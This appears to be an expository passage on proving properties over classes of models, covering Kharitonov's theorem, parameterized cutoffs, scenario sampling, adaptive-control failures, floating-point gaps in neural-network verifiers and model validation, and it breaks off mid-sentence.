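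The same weakness can affect learned dynamics models, which predict what a robot's surroundings will do next. Developers often train several on the same recordings from different random starting points and treat disagreement between them as a warning that a prediction is unreliable. But if every recording comes from a dry floor, all the models may predict that the wheels will grip a wet one. Because the models agree, there is no warning, and a planner looking for the fastest route may choose one that depends on that grip.

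## When does checking a few models settle the whole class?

Checking a few models can settle the question for infinitely many others when a theorem guarantees that no other model in the class does worse. Without such a theorem, agreement among the few may only mean that they share a mistake. Engineers can still check models picked at random and show that failures are probably rare. They can also work out what the agreeing models have in common and prove that every model with that feature gives the same result.

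### Four polynomials for an infinite class

Engineers can read the stability of a linear system from a polynomial. Suppose a disturbance y obeys the equation

y‴ + a₂y″ + a₁y′ + a₀y = 0.

Then e^(st) is a solution whenever s is a root of s³ + a₂s² + a₁s + a₀. Every disturbance dies out if all the roots have negative real parts, in which case engineers call the polynomial stable.

Now suppose the engineers know only that each coefficient lies in some interval. In 1978, Vladimir Kharitonov proved that if the coefficients can vary independently, just four polynomials decide whether the whole class is stable. Each of them uses only the lowest and highest values:

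| | Constant | s | s² | s³ | s⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | low | low | high | high | low |
| K2 | high | low | low | high | high |
| K3 | high | high | low | low | high |
| K4 | low | high | high | low | low |

The pattern continues for higher powers. If these four polynomials are stable, so is every polynomial in the class. Ten uncertain coefficients give 1,024 combinations of extremes, but checking these four is still enough.

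For a cubic that starts with s³, this isn't surprising. Such a polynomial is stable when its coefficients are positive and a₂a₁ is greater than a₀. The worst case obviously has the lowest a₂ and a₁ and the highest a₀, which is K2. For a polynomial that starts with s⁴, the condition is

a₃a₂a₁ > a₁² + a₃²a₀.

Here a₁ appears on both sides, so it isn't clear whether a high or a low value is worse.

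One common proof uses a moving rectangle. It replaces s with jω, as for the water tank, so the even powers of s affect only the real part of the polynomial's value and the odd powers affect only the imaginary part. At each ω, the values of all the polynomials in the class therefore fill a rectangle in the complex plane, and the values of the four Kharitonov polynomials are its corners. If the coefficients change gradually, a polynomial can become unstable only when a root crosses the imaginary axis, which makes its value zero at some jω. So it is enough to show that the rectangle never contains zero.

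When ω is 0, the rectangle is a piece of the positive real axis, so zero is outside it. For zero to get inside as ω increases, an edge would have to cross zero. Suppose a horizontal edge does, with its left end on the negative real axis and its right end on the positive real axis. Each end is the value of a stable polynomial, which turns anticlockwise around zero as ω increases, so the right end must be rising while the left end sinks. But the edge stays horizontal, so this can't happen. The same argument works for vertical edges.

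Stefan, Welters and Elsinger (2025), in *Kharitonov's Theorem with Degree Drop*, give a different proof and apply the theorem to an example class of polynomials. The constant lies between 10 and 21, the coefficient of s between 46 and 50, that of s² between 38 and 40, that of s³ between 6 and 12, and that of s⁴ between 0 and 1. All four Kharitonov polynomials are stable, so every polynomial in the class is stable. Kharitonov's original proof didn't cover this example, because the coefficient of s⁴ can be zero. A 1992 extension required checking two more polynomials, but a 1996 paper showed that they were unnecessary.

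### When the coefficients move together

In a real system, one physical quantity often affects several coefficients at once. Consider

s³ + ts² + ts + c, where t = 1 + 4x and c = 0.9 + 24x.

Let x be the load on a vehicle, from 0 when it is empty to 1 when it is full. The polynomial is stable when t² is greater than c:

| Load x | t² | c | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12.9 | No |
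| 1 | 25 | 24.9 | Yes |

The difference t² − c equals 16x² − 16x + 0.1, which is negative for every x between about 0.006 and 0.994. An engineer who tested the vehicle empty and full would find it stable both times, but it is unstable with almost any load in between.

Kharitonov's test would have detected this. If we ignore the link and let each coefficient vary separately, K2 is s³ + s² + s + 24.9, which is unstable. If all four polynomials are stable, so is any class with linked coefficients inside the same intervals. But a linked class can be stable even if one of the four isn't. For example, suppose c is always half of t, and t lies between 1 and 5. Every polynomial in this class is stable because t² is greater than t/2, but K2 is now s³ + s² + s + 2.5, which is unstable and isn't in the class.

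Feedback creates links like these because the controller's fixed polynomials multiply the plant's uncertain ones, so each uncertain coefficient appears in several places. For this case, *Improved Results on Robust Stability of Multivariable Interval Control Systems* cites the Box Theorem, which requires checking the edges between Kharitonov polynomials as well as the corners. If the plant is a ratio of two uncertain polynomials, there are at most 32 edges. Only one number varies along each edge, so engineers can look for unstable stretches as we did with the load x. For more complicated links, they usually need the bounds of μ-analysis.

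### Protocols with any number of participants

A class can also be infinite because the system can have any number of parts. Suppose computers in a ring pass a token around, and only the computer that holds the token may use the printer. A model checker can test a ring of five or six computers, but the designer wants to know that the protocol works for any number.

A cutoff is a size c such that if the property holds in every system with up to c participants, it holds in systems of every size. Allen Emerson and Kedar Namjoshi showed in 1995 that the cutoff for token rings is four when the property concerns every pair of participants, such as "no two computers ever print at the same time".

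The rest of the ring affects any two computers, A and B, only by holding up the token. The token goes from A to B either directly or through other computers, and the same is true on the way back. The property can't refer to the exact number of steps, so a hundred computers in between have the same effect as one. The largest ring that needs checking therefore contains A, B and one computer in each gap between them.

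Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues (2013), in *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems*, extended this idea to other arrangements. If a property concerns k computers, checking rings of up to 2k computers is enough, and k + 1 computers are enough if each can pass the token to any other. They also corrected an earlier paper, which had claimed the 2k cutoff for too many properties. In rings, the cutoff fails for some properties that mix "for every computer" with "there is a computer".

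Cutoffs depend on strict assumptions. The computers must run identical programs, each must eventually pass the token on, and the token can't carry a message. According to Aminof and colleagues, if the token carries even a single bit, no algorithm can decide in general whether a safety property holds for rings of every size. The problem is also undecidable if the ring runs both ways and the computers can choose where to send the token and which side to accept it from. Neither case can have a cutoff, because checking every size up to the cutoff would decide the problem.

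Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen had already proved in 1986 that the general problem is undecidable. A system with n participants can simulate the first n steps of any computer program and sound an alarm if the program finishes within those steps. The alarm stays silent in systems of every size only if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide this for every program. If the program finishes after exactly a million steps, every system with fewer than a million participants passes the check.

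A cutoff can help people design systems as well as check them. For some properties of a single computer, checking a ring of two is enough, and *Parameterized Synthesis Case Study* (2014) explains how this lets people design a protocol for any number of computers by designing one for two. *Tractable Verification of Model Transformations* (2026) proves a cutoff for programs that translate one software model into another. It comes from restrictions on the programming language, such as rules that match only patterns of limited size, so it doesn't require identical participants.

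### Drawing models at random

If no theorem identifies the worst cases, engineers can choose models at random. Suppose that more than a fraction ε of the class fails. Each random draw then passes with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent draws all pass with a probability below (1 − ε)^N. To keep this probability at or below β, choose

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

If ε is 1% and β is one in a million, N is 1,375. So if 1,375 randomly drawn models all pass, we can be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of the class fails. Fewer passes leave room for more failures:

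| Random models, all passing | Share that may still fail, at 95% confidence | At 99.9999% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 94% |
| 24 | 12% | 44% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,375 | 0.2% | 1.0% |

N depends only on ε and β, so it is the same whether the models have one uncertain number or a thousand. Nobody has to know in advance where the failures are. Testing the vehicle at both extreme loads misses its instability, but testing it at a single random load x would reveal it 98.7% of the time.

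For the robot at the junction, checking extreme values finds a failure in fewer checks than drawing values at random. About 7% of the rectangle of possible values for p and q fails the requirement, so five robots drawn uniformly at random from it would all pass about 70% of the time. A 95% chance of finding a failure takes 43 draws, but a single check at the corner with the highest p and the lowest q finds one.

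The percentages in the table apply only to random draws from a stated distribution. The three engineers built M1, M2 and M3 by hand, and all three lie on one line through the rectangle. Nor did anyone draw the 24 climate models that Pennell and Reichler studied from a population of possible climate models. We therefore can't use the table to conclude that at most 12% of possible climate models would disagree with them, even if all 24 agreed. (Software testers are in a better position, because they can list a program's possible settings and draw from the list.)

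Even with a proper sample, you can't tell which models make up the failing 1%, and the real system may be one of them. The guarantee is also weaker if someone chooses the conditions after the test. A drone that fails only in the worst 1% of weather may look safe in a random sample of days. But if a hospital uses it only when storms have closed the roads, most of its flights could take place in that 1%.

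### Designing with random samples

The formula assumes that the engineers finished the design before they sampled the models. If they adjust a controller until it works for all 1,375 models, its success on those models is weaker evidence that it works for the whole class. The scenario approach, which Giuseppe Calafiore, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti developed in the 2000s, accounts for this.

The designer draws N models and finds the best design that satisfies the requirement for all of them. If the design has d adjustable numbers and the optimization problem is convex, the probability that the design fails for more than a fraction ε of the class is at most

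Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i models out of N. With one adjustable number, this is just (1 − ε)^N, as before. With ten, N rises from 1,375 to about 3,300 for the same ε and β.

*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) applies the approach to Markov decision processes. Each draw fixes all the unknown probabilities, which leaves an ordinary model that a program such as Storm can check. In the simplest version, the only adjustable number is the bound itself. For example, if we draw 1,375 robots and the worst of them has a 12.6% chance of eventually colliding, we can be 99.9999% confident that at most 1% of the class has a higher risk.

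Usually the requirement is fixed in advance and some of the sampled models fail it. If 20 out of 100 fail, the method guarantees with 90% confidence that at least 65.4% of the class passes. This is lower than the 80% that passed in the sample because the sample may, by chance, have a lower failure rate than the class. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) presented an earlier version of the method that contained a technical error. The corrected bounds for samples with failures are slightly weaker.

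The main example is a drone carrying a payload through a valley. It has to reach its target safely with a probability of at least 90%, and 900 uncertain parameters describe the weather. According to Badings and colleagues, methods that split the parameter space into safe and unsafe regions can't handle more than a few tens of parameters. Their own method processed 5,000 draws of the parameters in under ten minutes. Because each draw sets the weather for the whole valley, the method preserves the links between the weather in different places, which a rectangular model would lose.

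If all the weather conditions were equally likely, the drone could meet the requirement on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence. When the researchers doubled the likelihood of wind in one direction, this figure fell to about 77%. The drone, the valley and the possible weather conditions stayed the same, so the drop came entirely from the changed probabilities. Like the standard methods for parametric models, this method assumes that the drone knows each day's weather and can choose a strategy to suit it.

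### Turning agreement into a theorem

Scientists who compare hand-built models can still prove something about a class if they find out why the models agree. Michael Weisberg describes four steps for doing this in *Robustness Analysis* (2005). First, they look for a result that a varied group of models share. Second, they look for a common structure that produces it. Third, they decide what that structure represents in the world. Fourth, they vary the situation to find out what would stop the structure from producing the result. The outcome is what Weisberg calls a robust theorem, which states that, other things being equal, a system with the structure will also show the result.

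Weisberg's example is the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills both predators and prey leaves relatively more prey. In the basic model, the two populations rise and fall forever, and the size of the swings depends on the starting numbers. Both features disappear if the prey have a limited food supply, but the principle still holds. It also holds in a third model, which limits how much each predator can eat. From models like these, ecologists concluded that the principle holds whenever the number of predators depends mostly on the prey's growth rate and the number of prey depends mostly on the predators' death rate.

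Sometimes scientists can prove that the structure leads to the result, but Weisberg acknowledges that they sometimes rely on judgement and experience instead.

### Proofs from signs alone

Richard Levins, who wrote about the intersection of independent lies, also helped to develop a way of proving such results without any numbers. Let u be the number of prey above their balance point, and v the number of predators above theirs. For small disturbances, suppose that

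du/dt = −au − bv and dv/dt = cu,

where a, b and c are positive. Extra prey slow the growth of the prey population because they compete for food, extra predators reduce it further, and extra prey help the predators multiply. The coefficients form a matrix with rows (−a, −b) and (c, 0). Solutions of the form e^(λt) must satisfy

λ² + aλ + bc = 0.

The two roots add up to −a and multiply to bc. If they are real, they have the same sign, so both are negative. If they are complex, each has a real part of −a/2. So the balance is stable for all positive values of a, b and c. An ecologist can be sure of this from the signs alone, a property called qualitative stability.

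The same equations prove the Volterra principle for a small dose of poison. Let the poison remove prey at a rate h and predators at a rate k, so that

du/dt = −au − bv − h and dv/dt = cu − k.

The new balance is at

u = k/c and v = −(h + ak/c)/b.

The prey have increased and the predators have decreased, whatever the positive values of a, b, c, h and k. The proof also allows h and k to differ, so the result doesn't depend on the equal death rates in Lehtinen's models.

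Writing out the matrix draws attention to its zero, which means that predators don't directly limit one another's growth. All three of Weisberg's models assume this. Suppose instead that predators fight over territory, so that dv/dt = cu − dv − k for some positive d. The balance is still stable for all positive values, but the change in the number of prey is now

u = (bk − dh)/(ad + bc).

If dh is greater than bk, the poison reduces the number of prey. For example, when a = b = c = k = 1, d = 2 and h = 3, u is −5/3 and v is −4/3 in units of a small dose. Weisberg's wording of the theorem allows for this case, since the predators' death rate no longer "mostly" controls the number of prey. But comparing the three models wouldn't have revealed this exception.

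The balance can also become unstable when predators are already nearly full. Extra prey can then protect one another by keeping the predators busy, which can turn −a into a positive number and make the balance unstable. The signs of the entries alone may not determine stability. Two competing species that each limit their own growth have a matrix with rows (−a, −b) and (−c, −d), which is stable only if ad is greater than bc.

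A robust theorem is conditional, so ecologists who want to apply it to a real lake still need evidence that the lake has the right structure. Weisberg suggests that if a sufficiently varied set of models all share a structure, the real system very likely has it too. This seems too optimistic, since models can share a structure just because ecologists find it convenient. The zero in the matrix may be an example. Weisberg's reply to Orzack and Sober, who had criticized robustness analysis as an attempt to confirm claims without data, is more convincing. Weisberg argues that comparing models only identifies the theorem, and that the reason to believe it applies to real animals comes from earlier evidence that such equations can describe populations.

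### Chemical networks of any speed

Chemists have a more powerful result of this kind. A network of reactions may have dozens of rate constants, which set how fast the reactions run, and many of them are hard to measure. In the 1970s, Martin Feinberg, Fritz Horn and Roy Jackson proved theorems that let chemists predict the behaviour of some networks without knowing any of these constants.

Take an enzyme E that turns a substance S into a product P, with every step reversible:

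E + S ⇌ ES ⇌ E + P.

The combinations on either side of the arrows are called complexes, and this network has three of them. They form one connected piece. There are two independent reactions, counting a reaction and its reverse as one. The deficiency of a network is

complexes − connected pieces − independent reactions,

which here is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0.

The deficiency-zero theorem has two conditions. This number must be zero, and whenever a chain of reactions leads from one complex to another, some chain must also lead back. A network that meets both conditions has exactly one steady state in which every substance is present, for any positive rate constants and any fixed total amounts of the materials. The network returns to that state after a small disturbance that leaves the totals unchanged. For the enzyme, the chemist can establish this for every combination of the four rate constants just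 by counting.

A small change in the network can make the rates matter. Suppose a substance A flows in and out of a vessel, two molecules of A can react to form three, and three can react to form two. Another ingredient, held at a constant level, supplies the extra material. The four complexes, which are nothing, A, 2A and 3A, form two connected pieces. There is only one independent reaction, because each reaction changes the amount of A by one molecule. The deficiency is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, so the theorem doesn't apply.

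If all four rate constants are 1, the amount of A changes at a rate of

1 − A + A² − A³,

and the only steady state is A = 1. But for another choice of constants, the rate is

6 − 11A + 6A² − A³ = −(A − 1)(A − 2)(A − 3).

Now there are three steady states, at 1, 2 and 3. The middle one is unstable, so the vessel ends up at 1 or 3 depending on how much A it contained at the start. A chemist who tried only the first set of constants would see no evidence of this.

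The theorem also assumes mass-action kinetics, meaning that each reaction's speed is proportional to the concentrations of its reactants multiplied together. The rate constants can have any positive values, but they have to stay the same during the reaction. If the reaction heats the vessel, they change, and the theorem no longer guarantees a single steady state.

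## What does a proof over a class still take for granted?

A proof over a class can't test an idealization that every member shares, such as the fixed rate constants in the deficiency-zero theorem. Control engineers learned this in the early 1980s, when systems became unstable in a few simulations despite stability proofs for large classes of plants.

### Controllers that tune themselves

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, so engineers can use it on a plant whose properties they don't know. In model reference adaptive control, the designer specifies a reference model that responds to commands in the desired way. The controller compares the plant's output with the reference model's and adjusts its gains to reduce the difference.

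A simple case shows why the proofs were so attractive. Suppose the plant obeys

dy/dt = −ay + bu,

where u is the control signal, b is positive, and a and b are otherwise unknown. The reference model is dm/dt = −cm + cr, where r is the command and c is positive. The controller sets u = gr + hy, and some ideal pair of gains would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model. Let e be the error y − m, and let G and H be the distances of g and h from their ideal values. Then

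de/dt = −ce + b(Gr + Hy).

Now let the controller change g at the rate −er and h at the rate −ey. The quantity V = e² + b(G² + H²) then changes at the rate

dV/dt = −2ce²,

because the other terms cancel. V can never rise, so the gains can't run away, and for any bounded command the error shrinks to zero. The controller never needs to know a, b or the ideal gains, and the proof holds for every a and every positive b.

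Around 1980, several groups proved similar results for more complicated plants. They assumed that the engineer knows an upper limit on the plant's order, which is roughly the number of quantities that describe its state. They also assumed that the engineer knows the plant's exact relative degree, which is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the control signal appears. In the example, the order and relative degree are both 1.

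Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when these assumptions are slightly wrong. The controller's design assumed a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), which is the example with a = 1 and b = 2. The simulated plant also contained

229/(s² + 30s + 229),

which the design left out. This extra part passes slow signals almost unchanged, and its own response dies away about 15 times as fast as the plant's. These were the main simulations:

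| Command | Disturbance added to the output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | None | Unstable |
| 0.3 + 2.0 sin 8t | None | No instability seen |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | Unstable |
| 2.0 | 0.5 sin 8t | Seemed to settle, then became unstable |
| 0 | 3.0, constant | Settled for a long time, then became unstable |

### Why the gains drifted

The constant disturbance is the easiest case to follow. The command is zero, so the controller treats the whole measured output, z, as error. Its rule for h becomes dh/dt = −z², which means that h can only fall. Write K for −h, the strength of the feedback. If K changes slowly, the output settles at

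z = 3/(1 + 2K).

This gets smaller as K grows but never reaches zero, so K never stops growing.

With the first-order plant alone, the growth wouldn't destabilize the loop, because that loop is stable for every positive K. With the extra part, stability depends on the polynomial

s³ + 31s² + 259s + 229 + 458K,

which is stable only if 31 × 259 is greater than 229 + 458K, or K is below about 17. Starting from the simulation's initial value of 0.65, K would take roughly 800 seconds to get there. In that time the measured error falls from 1.3 to less than 0.1, so an operator would see the control getting better and better until the loop failed.

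Making the disturbance smaller only delays the failure. Rohrs and his co-authors found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance's size. An offset of 0.03 instead of 3 would take 10,000 times as long to cause instability, or about three months. With a constant command, sinusoidal disturbances caused the same drift at every frequency the researchers tried.

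The failures at 16.1 radians per second had a different cause. At that frequency, the plant and the extra part together delay a wave by half a cycle, so a correction increases the error. The adaptation also multiplies the error by other signals of the same frequency, which amplifies the wave more and more. When the command contained this frequency, the loop became unstable even though the gains were still well inside the range that would have been safe if they had stopped changing.

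The proofs excluded this because they relied on the plant's response never lagging by more than a quarter of a cycle, which is true of a first-order plant at every frequency. The class in the example includes plants a thousand times faster or slower than 2/(s + 1), but none with even a small extra lag. A small-gain proof would have allowed for some extra lag at high frequencies.

### Repairs

Rohrs and colleagues report that filtering out the fast signals doesn't work. A filter on the plant's output left the basic problem unchanged, and a filter on the error only lowered the frequency that caused instability. They advised engineers to use these algorithms only with safeguards, such as a backup controller known to be stable.

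The control theorist Karl Johan Åström gave another explanation in a commentary printed with the paper. A constant command gives only enough information to determine one gain, but the controller adjusts two. To hold the example's output at 2, the control signal has to be 1, and any gains with 2g + 2h = 1 give that signal. The pair g = 1.5 and h = −1 works, but so does g = 20.5 and h = −20, which is past the stability limit. A disturbance can push the gains along this line from one pair to the other.

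A sinusoidal command determines both gains because the response has both a size and a timing. Åström argued that the drift stops if the command varies slowly enough to avoid exciting the omitted dynamics and strongly enough to outweigh the disturbances. If engineers can't count on such commands, they can add small test signals or switch the adaptation off when the data are uninformative. Several practical adaptive systems already did something like this. Rohrs and his co-authors accepted that varied commands help, but warned that a controller may still tolerate only extremely small errors.

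Another repair is to keep the gains within preset limits. In the example, capping K at 10 would stop the drift before it reached 17. The cap needs its own proof, because the loop at 16.1 radians per second failed even though its gains were in the safe range. *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, by Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, gives such a proof for linear plants in which sensors can measure every state.

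### Controllers built inexactly

Robust design usually assumes that engineers can build the controller exactly, which is impossible in practice, as *Non-Fragile H∞ Robust Controllers* (Moreira, 2002) points out. Resistors differ from their labeled values, and computers round numbers. A robust controller may tolerate large errors in the plant but only very small ones in itself.

In 1997, Keel and Bhattacharyya argued that many published optimal and robust controllers were fragile, meaning that a tiny change in their coefficients could make the control loop unstable. One example was a μ-synthesis controller for an electromagnetic suspension. They concluded that it could tolerate a change of only about 10⁻¹³ percent in its coefficients.

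Moreira and Basilio, in *Fragility problem revisited*, traced this figure to how Keel and Bhattacharyya measured change. Keel and Bhattacharyya had divided the size of the smallest destabilizing change by the size of the whole list of coefficients, one of which was about −8 × 10¹⁷. The change was almost entirely in a coefficient of 1,468, which had to fall by 80%. Moreira and Basilio instead calculated how far every coefficient could be wrong, as a percentage of its own value, and found a tolerance of 6.58%.

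Another controller remained fragile by Moreira and Basilio's measure, tolerating errors of only 0.0377%. That tolerance is ample for numbers stored in a modern computer but far too small for ordinary resistors, which may be off by 1%. The two researchers blamed the design goal, which was to optimize a single stability margin.

Mäkilä had made a similar objection in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Makila, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). Mäkilä argued that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, and that a different optimization criterion or a different way of building the controller would fix it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point in a reply published with the comment.

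Moreira and Basilio seem right that robust design doesn't have to produce fragile controllers. But a proof that covers only errors in the plant doesn't show whether a particular controller is fragile. They checked this with another proof over a class, which held the plant fixed and let the controller's coefficients vary. It used the 32-edge test that extends Kharitonov's theorem, and a separate method based on linear programming should give the same tolerance. Neither calculation covers simultaneous errors in the plant and the controller.

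### Proofs in exact arithmetic

Computers usually run neural networks with floating-point numbers, which keep only a limited number of digits. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding 1 gives 1.

Programs called verifiers try to prove that an image classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The class here consists of images, and the proof assumes the same idealized network for all of them, one that calculates with perfect precision. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) showed in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a property proved for this network may not hold for the one people run.

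They added a few neurons to a network that recognizes handwritten digits. These neurons calculate a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the network works normally or gives wrong answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. They tried eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed a backdoor triggered by a precision other than its own.

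Another version reacted to the order in which numbers were added. It worked normally in seven of the eight combinations of software, hardware and batch size tested, but its accuracy fell to 0.11% in the eighth, which used a graphics processor to classify one image at a time. Six of the ten configurations missed this backdoor.

These networks were sabotaged, so the results don't show how often ordinary ones are affected. Murray (2026) also examined this question in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The method under test proves robustness from a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as the image changes. Its implementation was formally verified and calculated with exact fractions, but it assumed that the network also calculated with exact fractions.

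For three normally trained networks, Murray found false guarantees only for image changes smaller than about two millionths. The standard tests allow changes of 0.141 to 0.3, and a search at those sizes found no false guarantee for any test image. The search could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks were tiny compared with the margins by which most images passed.

Murray then added a million to the output of every neuron in one layer of the digit network and cancelled it in the next. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near a million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so adding a million to 0.02 and subtracting it again gives 0. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the verified program certified 9,549 of 10,000 images as robust. For 24 of those, Murray found a permitted change that changed the network's answer.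 In a similarly altered network for colour photographs, 370 guarantees (7.9% of those issued) were false.

Murray's repair adds a proved limit on rounding error to the original test, and the resulting program rejected every guarantee that the searches had refuted. The repair still relies on standard rounding rules. A computer has checked the mathematics, but a separate, unverified Python program issues the guarantees.

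A proof that covers every way of running a network would be harder. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the worst order of addition is NP-hard and expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about the hardware and software.

### Verified programs and unverified surroundings

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and is supposed to keep them consistent when messages arrive late or servers crash. The researchers spent more than eight months on the search and found 16 bugs:

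| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | Verdi deleted its old backup before safely writing the new one |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | Incompatible libraries could make incorrect programs pass |

None of the bugs was in the protocols that coordinate the servers. Mature systems without proofs have many bugs in these protocols, so the proofs seem to have prevented them here. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified parts, also had no bugs in its connecting code.

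Many of the bugs arose because the verified code needed something its surroundings didn't provide. Chapar's algorithm, for instance, needed a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. Verdi's proof didn't cover memory, and code generated from the verified program could run out of it when a server more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up.

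The specification bug in IronFleet is more debatable. The program guarded against duplicate requests, but Fonseca and colleagues disabled the guard by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and that their definition of correctness didn't include protection against duplicates, and they added a comment to the code saying so. Some users would probably want a definition that includes it, because a duplicate request could, for example, charge a customer twice.

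### Sorting the leftover assumptions

These cases suggest five kinds of assumption that can survive a class proof. Comparing a few concrete models helps with some of them:

| Assumption | Example | What comparing models can do |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical form | The plant is first-order | Reveal the effect if one model has another form |
| Omitted variables | Sensor offsets, computer memory | Reveal the effect if some modeller includes them |
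| Independence between uncertain parts | Two pumps fail separately | Reveal the effect if one model links them |
| Implementation | Exact coefficients and sums | Help only if people also run the deployed system |
| Specification | Duplicate requests are acceptable | Nothing if every model faces the same requirement |

Assuming independence can be harmless or dangerous. If an engineer overlooks a link between coefficients, a proof by Kharitonov's theorem is still valid but more conservative than necessary. But suppose a cooling system fails only if two pumps both fail, and each fails with a probability of at most 0.001. If every model in the class multiplies the two probabilities, the proved bound is one in a million. If ice can block both pumps at once, the real risk could be as high as one in a thousand. Wider intervals wouldn't expose the mistake, because every model in the class would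 still multiply the probabilities.

An ensemble can vary the form of the equations, which a class often fixes. Rohrs and his co-authors exposed the weakness in the adaptive proofs by simulating a few concrete plants, but they had to choose the right tests. They would have seen no problem if they had tried only the command at 8 radians per second, or if they had stopped the run with the constant disturbance after five minutes. The models in an ensemble can also share an omission. Most climate models, for example, leave out Antarctic meltwater.

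A class, however, covers combinations that nobody would think to try. The suspension controller has 14 uncertain coefficients, so their highest and lowest values alone form 16,384 combinations. The proof of the 6.58% tolerance covers all of these and every combination of values in between.

### Are the assumptions at least explicit?

One argument for proofs is that anyone can read their assumptions, even when those assumptions are false. The adaptive control proofs, for example, explicitly stated a condition on the relative degree. An engineer who knew that every physical system has some fast dynamics could see that no real plant satisfied it exactly. The theorems didn't show how much a small violation would matter.

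The assumption is easier to miss with fragile controllers. An engineer has to notice that a robustness theorem lists permitted errors in the plant but none in the controller.

The neural network verifiers are a worse case, because some of their developers claimed that their results were sound under floating-point arithmetic. These developers had accounted for rounding in the verifier's own calculations, but their proofs were still about a network that never rounds. A user could easily have taken this claim as a guarantee about the deployed network. By contrast, the developers of the verified program that Murray tested had stated that its guarantees assumed exact arithmetic in the network.

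In the distributed systems, some of the assumptions weren't written down anywhere. A proof checker rejects any step whose premise is missing, so every premise the reasoning uses has to be written down. But no step uses the premise that a real disk behaves like the disk in the model, or that the server has enough memory, so a proof can be complete without stating either.

A proof makes only some of its assumptions explicit, but it does show where the verified part ends, which helped Fonseca and his co-authors decide what to test. Most of the bugs lay in interface code, typically only a few hundred lines long, so they built a testing toolkit that concentrates on the boundary between verified and unverified parts. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Climate scientists have no such boundary to test, so they had to compare their models' errors to find out how much the models shared.

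## Can data show that the class contains the real system?

Data can show that a class of models doesn't contain the real system, but they can't prove that it does. Engineers can only test a system on some inputs, and it may behave differently on others. Even so, Waszak and Andrisani (1999) observed in *Uncertainty Modeling via Frequency Domain Model Validation* that most work on robust control assumes the class contains the real system.

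### Rejecting a class

In *Model Validation* (1992), Smith and Doyle developed a direct test of coverage. Engineers record the system's inputs and outputs, then ask whether any model in the class, combined with a permitted amount of noise, could have produced exactly that record. If none could, the data refute the class. If one could, the class survives, but the next experiment may still refute it. Smith and Doyle therefore considered the word "validation" misleading, since "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it".

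For example, suppose the nominal model of a pump delivers exactly the flow that the controller commands. The class allows the pump to be up to 20% too strong or too weak, and the flow meter to be wrong by up to 0.5 litres per minute. If the command is u, the meter reads

y = (1 + δ)u + w, where |δ| ≤ 0.2 and |w| ≤ 0.5.

The class permits any reading from 7.5 to 12.5 at a command of 10, so a reading of 13 shows that the class does not contain the real system. Both limits would have to be 20% larger for the class to permit that reading.

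A reading of 10.4 doesn't refute the class, but the pump may be 4% too strong or the meter may read 0.4 too high. Smith and Doyle point out that either kind of error can often explain a misfit, so engineers have to run more experiments to tell them apart. For example, at a command of 100, a pump that is 4% too strong would give a reading of 104, while the meter error alone would give 100.4.

Engineers also have to decide whether one model must explain all the experiments. Suppose two tests at a command of 10 give readings of 12.4 and 7.8. Each reading on its own is consistent with the class. But the first requires a pump at least 19% too strong, and the second a pump at least 17% too weak, so no pump of constant strength explains both. If the class lets the pump's strength change between tests, it fits both readings. Engineers can make almost any class fit the data by loosening it like this,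 but it is harder to prove anything about a looser class.

Smith and Doyle's test used measurements broken down by frequency and assumed that disturbances have limited total energy. They acknowledged that this severely restricts which experiments engineers can use. In *A time-domain approach to model validation*, Poolla, Khargonekar and colleagues (1994) worked directly with measurements over time and reduced the question to optimization problems that computers can solve efficiently.

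Experiments can also search for the worst case. *Data-Driven Estimation of Structured Singular Values* (Guerrero, Lakshminarayanan and Rojas, 2025) presents a way to estimate μ, the measure of how close a loop with several uncertain parts is to instability. The method doesn't need a model of the known part of the system. It sends a signal through the system, adjusts the signal according to the response, and repeats. In simulations, its results were comparable to those of standard software that had the model. The method gives only a lower bound on μ, so it can expose a dangerous error but can't prove that the loop is stable.

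### From counts to intervals

When a system behaves partly at random, almost any record is possible, so engineers use statistics instead. They count how often each transition occurs and put an interval around the observed frequency. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple way to do this. In N independent attempts, the probability that the observed frequency is wrong by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2Nε²). To keep this probability at or below δ, choose

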